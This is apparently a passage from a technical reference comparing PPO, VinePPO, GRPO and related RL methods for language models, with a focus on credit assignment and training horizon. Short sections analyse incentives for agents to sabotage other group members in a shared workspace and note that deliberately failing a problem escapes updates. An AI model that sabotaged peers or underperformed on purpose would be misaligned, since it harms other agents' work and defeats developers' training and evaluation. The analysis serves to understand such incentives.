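The recipes differ greatly in how much they depend on the critic. The last column gives the share of the final reward that directly reaches a token 100 steps before the end of a 1,000-token response:

| Recipe | λ for the actor | λ for the critic's target | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
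| *AlpacaFarm* | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| PPO as run by Kazemnejad and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.95 or 0.99 | 1 | 0.6% or 37% |
| *VAPO* | 0.98 at this length | 1 | 13% |

### Can the critic tell a good step from a bad one?

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested critics directly in two models, of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, that they trained on school-level and competition maths problems. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the model complete it 256 times and counted how often the answer was right. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the best one. For most of the 7-billion-parameter model's training on competition problems, PPO's critic did little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

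Yet the same critics scored well on the usual measure, with estimates that accounted for 70 to 90% of the variation in true values. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) offers a possible explanation for both findings. It reports that PPO critics distinguish one response from another but miss changes in value within a response, a fault it calls value flattening. A critic that distinguishes easy problems from hard ones can score well overall without identifying which step solved the problem. When λ is below 1, the actor's updates depend on those step-by-step differences in value.

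VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces the critic with fresh samples. Generation can easily restart from any point in a text, so the method has the current model complete each partial solution nine times and uses the average score as that partial solution's value. The advantage of a reasoning step is the value after the step minus the value before it.

On competition problems, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy with the smaller model in a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time. With the larger model, it needed about 36% of the steps and two-thirds of the time. Individual steps took up to five times as long because of the extra sampling. VinePPO's final accuracy was also higher than that of PPO and GRPO with both models on both sets of problems.

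VinePPO's gain over PPO probably came from less noise rather than less bias. Kazemnejad and colleagues had searched values of λ from 0.95 to 1 for their PPO runs and settled on 1. At that setting, the critic's errors can't bias the average update, and neither can errors in VinePPO's estimates. The experiment shows that accurate step-by-step credit speeds up learning, but not how much damage the same critic would have done at λ = 0.95.

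Making the critic larger may not help. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model. The errors were about the same at every size but varied sharply between the ten runs at each size. Shan, Zhong and colleagues suggest that judging a partial solution can require more computation than a network performs in a single pass. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) also questioned, on theoretical grounds, how faithful a learned value function can be in long reasoning.

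Shan and colleagues therefore had the critic write out its reasoning before scoring the chance of success from 0 to 10. They compared how often the two kinds of critic picked the best of several continuations:

| Number of continuations | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The effect on the actor was smaller. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9% with the reasoning critic, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. Each training iteration with the reasoning critic required about 2.1 times the computation of standard PPO. VC-PPO led GRPO by only 0.2 points here, compared with about 10 points in Yuan and colleagues' longer runs, so the benefit of an ordinary critic varies a good deal with the model and the training setup.

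The reasoning critic's prompt includes the actor's size and a running average of the actor's recent rewards, because the value of a partial solution depends on who will finish it. Even GPT-5, prompted with this information but not trained for the task, made much larger errors than the trained critic. Critics don't ordinarily receive information about the actor, and here it could affect credit across episodes. If the advantage sum continued into the next response, an answer that raised the running average could gain credit by raising the critic's next estimate. Shan and colleagues end the sum with the response, so the average gives the critic context without letting an answer gain credit this way.

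### Critics for longer tasks

Developers have a reason to keep the critic for long agent tasks, where the final outcome may arrive only after hours of work. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) makes this argument and also uses a frozen critic as the reward. Training on the critic's raw estimates gave higher accuracy than PPO trained on checked answers. Rounding the estimates to a yes or no removed that advantage but made training more stable. The experiments used only one family of 4-billion-parameter models on maths problems. Replacing the reward in this way doesn't by itself lengthen the horizon, because a critic that predicts the outcome of one response provides no information about the next.

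Developers have also used the repaired form of PPO outside maths. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers through their graphical interface. Its training combined a pretrained critic, separate λ values and the length-dependent formula from *VAPO*. *S3AC* reports training with a critic at 397 billion parameters, which suggests that computing demands alone don't rule out critics for large models.

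Other researchers try to assign credit more precisely without training a separate value network. *VICT* (2026) notes that dropping the critic is attractive for long agent tasks but leaves open how to divide credit for one final outcome among many actions. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Tan, Yang and colleagues have the language model reassess each step once the outcome is known. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this improved success rates over GRPO by 7.7% on a simulated shop and 13.8% on simulated household tasks.

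All this work concerns how credit is assigned within an episode. The maths experiments use separate problems, so there were no effects of one episode on the next for even a perfect critic to estimate. The better results of VC-PPO and *VAPO* and the failures of ordinary critics are therefore not evidence about whether a good critic can make training farsighted across episodes. Testing that would require successive episodes that share something, such as a memory file, and comparing PPO runs that differ only in whether the critic's estimate includes expected rewards from later episodes. None of these studies made that comparison.

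Published recipes may also differ from what the largest companies do. Frontier laboratories seldom disclose their training algorithms in detail, and Hu and colleagues remark that even DeepSeek, which released its model's weights, outlined its training only briefly. Park's essay describes variants of PPO and GRPO as dominant in reinforcement learning for language models, but an outsider couldn't tell from the algorithm's name alone whether training is myopic across episodes. They would also need to know where each return ends, whether the code bootstraps there, and which files or memories persist from one training task to the next.

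## GRPO and other critic-free methods: does removing the critic change the horizon?

Many language model developers have dropped the critic. The best-known critic-free method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt. Dropping the critic removes the value estimate that could carry credit from one episode to another. It needn't shorten the horizon within an episode, because training can still use the final reward to credit every token directly.

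### How GRPO scores a group

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO's critic is typically about as large as the model it helps to train, so it takes up a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, since a reward model usually scores only the last token while the critic has to be accurate at every token. GRPO does without it as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G responses to one prompt.
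2. A checking program or reward model gives each response i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/std.
4. Every token in response i gets the advantage Aᵢ, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25. For rewards of this kind the standard deviation is √(mean × (1 − mean)), as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows, which here is 0.433. Each token of a correct response gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each token of a wrong one gets −0.58. Other groups of eight come out like this:

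| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The original experiments sampled 64 responses per question. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. GRPO became popular after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which used it to train a much larger model with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Each training step covered 32 questions with 16 responses to each. The first version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), removing the critic saves close to half the memory a training run needs.

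### GRPO's relatives

Several similar methods differ from GRPO in what they subtract from the reward or what they divide it by.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the *other* responses from each response's reward and doesn't rescale the difference. In the example above, a correct response gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this advantage estimate is unbiased.

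Dr. GRPO removes two divisions from GRPO's objective, one by the standard deviation and one by the length of the response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposed the change, argues that dividing by length favors short correct answers and penalizes long wrong ones too lightly. Removing both divisions leaves PPO's objective with the observed return and an unbiased baseline. The paper also found the length division in five open-source PPO implementations, so removing the critic didn't cause that problem.

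DAPO weights every token in a group equally, according to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025). It also discards groups whose responses all got the same reward.

REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of one group's. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *REINFORCE++* that GRPO's advantages can explode when the rewards in a group are almost equal. No advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7, or about 2.65, however close the rewards are, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn trivial differences in reward into large differences in advantage.

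Newer variants mostly try to get more information out of each group. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) adds a second objective based on preferences implied by the group's rewards. The paper also describes TreeRPO, which assigns group-relative rewards at intermediate points in a branching solution. Other variants combine critic-based and critic-free methods. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), EVPO chooses between a learned and a sampled baseline, and Tether mixes them.

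Changing the divisor changes what training optimizes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a result that, for large groups and apart from clipping, GRPO acts like RLOO with a prompt's success rate p replaced by 2 arcsin √p. That function's slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a small improvement in p counts about five times as much on a prompt the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time. Both objectives depend only on success at the current prompt.

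### The same reach within a response, with less precision

PPO at γ = 1 and λ = 1 gives every token the full final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point. GRPO instead subtracts the group's mean reward and then rescales, so the reward still reaches every token without discounting. Hu, Liu and colleagues describe the group-sampling version of their method as formally equivalent to PPO at these settings, with batch normalization in place of the critic.

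GRPO is therefore no more myopic within an episode than PPO at λ = 1. It can be less myopic than PPO at λ = 0.95, where nearly all the credit for early tokens comes from the critic.

What GRPO loses is precision. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem, makes a mistake that cuts the chance to 20%, then notices and corrects it, which raises the chance to 90%. The answer turns out to be right. With an accurate critic and a group mean of 0.6, the advantages before any scaling are:

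| Method | The mistake | The correction |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| PPO, λ = 0 | −0.4 | +0.7 |

When a response makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, GRPO reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction. Over many responses, GRPO still discourages the mistake because answers containing it fail more often, but this takes more samples. PPO can penalize the mistake immediately if λ is low and the critic recognizes it. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that critics are unlikely to manage this in long reasoning, since the model may later revise or contradict what the critic has just judged.

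The two methods also differ when a response hits its length limit. A critic can estimate the rewards the unfinished episode would have earned, whereas GRPO uses only the rewards already received. If an unfinished solution scores 0, GRPO treats all its tokens as part of a failure, however promising the work was. The length limit then sets the horizon. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, its accuracy and response length both jumped.

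DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, also evaluates a version that scores each reasoning step separately. In this version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later steps, so it still includes rewards through the end of the response.

### PPO against GRPO

Early comparisons on language models mostly favored dropping the critic. *Back to Basics* (2024) reported that plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate on every combination of dataset and base model it tested, and that RLOO also beat PPO. When Hu, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve competition problems with Python, REINFORCE++ with a group baseline averaged 24.1%, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%.

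Results like these depend heavily on how PPO uses its critic. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on MATH at λ = 0.95 but nearly caught up at λ = 1. This agrees with the work on repairing PPO for long reasoning, where the problem was reliance on a poor critic.

Critics have done better outside language tasks. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and other critic-free baselines on five standard control tasks, with ten runs per configuration. PPO did much better on four of them, but on CartPole, a short pole-balancing task, it often reached the maximum score and then collapsed. The researchers caution that PPO's CartPole result may be too low because they hadn't tuned it much.

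One of their tasks, a running robot called HalfCheetah, shows how removing the critic can shorten the horizon indirectly. With γ at 1, none of the critic-free methods learned anything useful. GRPO did best there at γ = 0.9, where a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its value. GRPO doesn't require such a steep discount, but without a critic, more distant rewards added too much noise. The grouping may have made this worse, since each group combined the output of eight parallel environments rather than eight attempts from the same starting point.

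Wei and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs. They varied the batch size, meaning the number of episodes per update, and how heavily PPO relied on its critic. Their explanation concerns the direction of the update. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true gradient, so that c = 1 means perfect alignment, and let ν measure the noise. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine is about

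c/√(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't correct a misaligned average. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. These figures are invented, though 4,000 is close to the noise Wei and colleagues measured for GRPO on HalfCheetah in 200-step episodes. With 100 episodes per batch, PPO's expected cosine is 0.33 and GRPO's is 0.16. GRPO's becomes higher than PPO's at about 5,700 episodes per batch.

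The training results broadly followed this pattern. The table shows the batch size at which GRPO caught up, for PPO with heavy and light reliance on the critic:

| Task | Longest episode | Against heavy reliance | Against light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
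| HalfCheetah | 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Maths problems | 4,096 tokens | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Command-line tasks | 65,536 tokens | Not tested | Level at 2,048 |

On the maths problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at the two smallest batch sizes. On the command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and all methods finished within 0.6 points of one another at 2,048. A critic could also reduce computation. PPO with 128 episodes per batch matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computation. The command-line results come from one training run per setting,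 so they are less certain than the others.

In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues also ran PPO at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline. This version scored within 0.004 of lightly bootstrapped PPO, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every batch size. A critic can therefore provide much of its benefit just by reducing noise, without changing which rewards count.

None of these comparisons measures behavior across episodes, because they all score performance on separate tasks.

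### No value estimate to leak

GRPO has no V(s′) to add at the end of an episode, so it can't bootstrap credit across the boundary, as PPO sometimes does. For the coding agent that leaves a note for its next session, PPO's net credit for the note ranged from −1 to about +3, depending on how the code marked the session's end. With GRPO, the note lowers the session's return by 1 whether the code sets "terminated" or "truncated", and whichever observation the environment sends back.

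GRPO would credit the note with about +3 only if the code summed the rewards from both sessions. LaMer does this deliberately for repeated attempts at a task, and a bug that failed to separate two sessions would have the same effect. If PPO already kept the sessions separate, its net credit for the note was already −1, and switching to GRPO would not change the horizon.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make GRPO penalize small sacrifices more than PPO does. Suppose GRPO samples eight copies of one round of the past-self game, all with the same previous action, and four of them cooperate. The cooperators' rewards are 1/2 lower, so their advantage is −1 and the defectors' is +1. If cooperating lowered the reward by only 0.01, the advantages would still be −1 and +1. When nothing else in the group varies, GRPO discourages a tiny sacrifice for a later episode as strongly as a large one.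 Dr. GRPO and RLOO don't divide by the standard deviation, so their advantages shrink with the sacrifice.

### When group members share a workspace

GRPO compares the responses in a group and assumes that they don't affect one another. This holds for maths problems and for agents that each get their own copy of the files, but not for attempts that run in the same workspace.

Suppose that one of eight agents in a shared workspace gives up 1/2 unit of its own reward to bring another agent 1 unit, perhaps by fixing a broken tool. The following figures are this reference's own calculation, before any division by the standard deviation:

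| Baseline | Change in helper's reward | Change in baseline | Change in helper's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's critic, before the action | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean of all eight (GRPO) | −0.5 | +0.0625 | −0.5625 |
| Mean of the other seven (RLOO) | −0.5 | +0.143 | −0.643 |

The group's total reward rises by 1/2, which raises GRPO's baseline by 1/16. If the helper had given up the same 1/2 without helping anyone, its advantage would have fallen by only 0.4375 under GRPO and 0.5 under RLOO. Training therefore penalizes the helper for its neighbor's gain as well as for its own loss.

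This happens because the baseline now depends on the action, so subtracting it changes the average update. The usual argument that RLOO is unbiased holds only if the other seven rewards are independent of the helper's choice. Here they aren't, so the average RLOO update pushes each agent to maximize its own reward *minus* the average reward of the others.

By the same arithmetic, an agent can raise its own advantage by sabotaging another agent. If it gives up 0.1 of its own reward to lower another agent's reward by 1, its advantage rises by 0.0375 under GRPO and 0.043 under RLOO. Harming one other group member raises the agent's advantage whenever the agent gives up less than a seventh of the reward that member loses.

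If the eight attempts run one after another, this becomes an effect across episodes. A note left by the first agent may raise the second agent's reward. That reward is part of the group baseline, which is subtracted from the first agent's reward to compute its advantage. Removing the critic eliminates one way for rewards in one episode to affect updates from another, but the group baseline adds a new one that discourages cooperation.

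Krueger and colleagues' context swapping also gives the benefit of cooperation to another agent, leaving the cooperator with only the loss. The group baseline goes further by subtracting part of the benefit. Unlike the agents in context swapping, those in a GRPO group are copies of one model, so the recipient's success also changes the policy that the helper used. In the example, the recipient's advantage rises by 0.9375, which reinforces what the recipient did, such as using the repaired tool, but gives no particular credit for repairing it.

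Developers can avoid the problem by giving each attempt its own copy of the workspace. If they want agents to help one another, pooling the reward within the group won't work, because all eight agents would receive the same reward and every advantage would be zero. They would instead need to compare several teams, each working in its own workspace.

### Filtered prompts, old data and chosen checkpoints

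Even when the responses in a group are independent, earlier episodes can influence later training in other ways, with or without a critic.

DAPO filters prompts by reward, discarding groups in which every response succeeds or every response fails. These groups have zero advantage, so removing them makes room in the batch for groups with nonzero advantages. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the advantages in the remaining groups are biased estimates, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. This bias affects how strongly training reinforces a response to the current prompt, but no reward from a later prompt enters the calculation. Filtering therefore changes the training data without crediting an action for its effect on later episodes.

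A behavior can still persist by preventing updates. If a model fails all eight attempts at a problem, it gets no update from them, whether it was unable to solve the problem or failed on purpose. But even a rare success can disrupt this. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight, and a lone success gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible for a group of that size. Training can leave the failures in place for a long time, but it doesn't reward them for keeping the model unchanged.

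DeepSeek filtered responses as well as prompts when training R1. It generated answers with a checkpoint from the first stage of reinforcement learning, kept the correct ones that were easy to read, and fine-tuned a model on about 600,000 reasoning samples. The earlier model's answers therefore shaped its successor. But the filter selected each answer for its own quality, not for whether training on it improved the successor's later rewards.

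Old data, however, can mix policies, which caused the Q-learner's error in the past-self game. Some systems keep updating the model while agents are still working, to avoid waiting for slow episodes. In Wei and colleagues' command-line experiments, an episode could come from a policy up to four versions old. If the policy's rate of cooperation has changed over those versions, the same error can make cooperating look better than it is.

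Weighting each action by the probability ratio ρ removes this error on average, provided clipping or masking doesn't interfere. Even without the correction, the error should be small. If four versions cooperate 50, 52, 54 and 56% of the time, this reference calculates from the earlier formula for the Q-learner's error that it adds only 0.002 to the apparent benefit of cooperating, compared with a penalty of 0.5. Whatever its size, the error doesn't credit an action for its own later effects.

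Choosing among checkpoints comes closest to rewarding effects across episodes, because it judges whole policies instead of single actions. Wei and colleagues kept the checkpoint from each maths run that scored best on 500 held-out problems. The problems were independent of each other, so a policy couldn't raise its score by helping its later attempts. If developers instead tested checkpoints on a series of sessions with a shared memory file, they might select one that left useful notes, even though GRPO had penalized every note during training.

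Developers who choose a policy once, at the end of a run, can only pick from those that training has produced. If they repeatedly resumed training from the policy they chose, the process would start to resemble population-based training, which produced cooperation in the past-self game even with REINFORCE as the learner.
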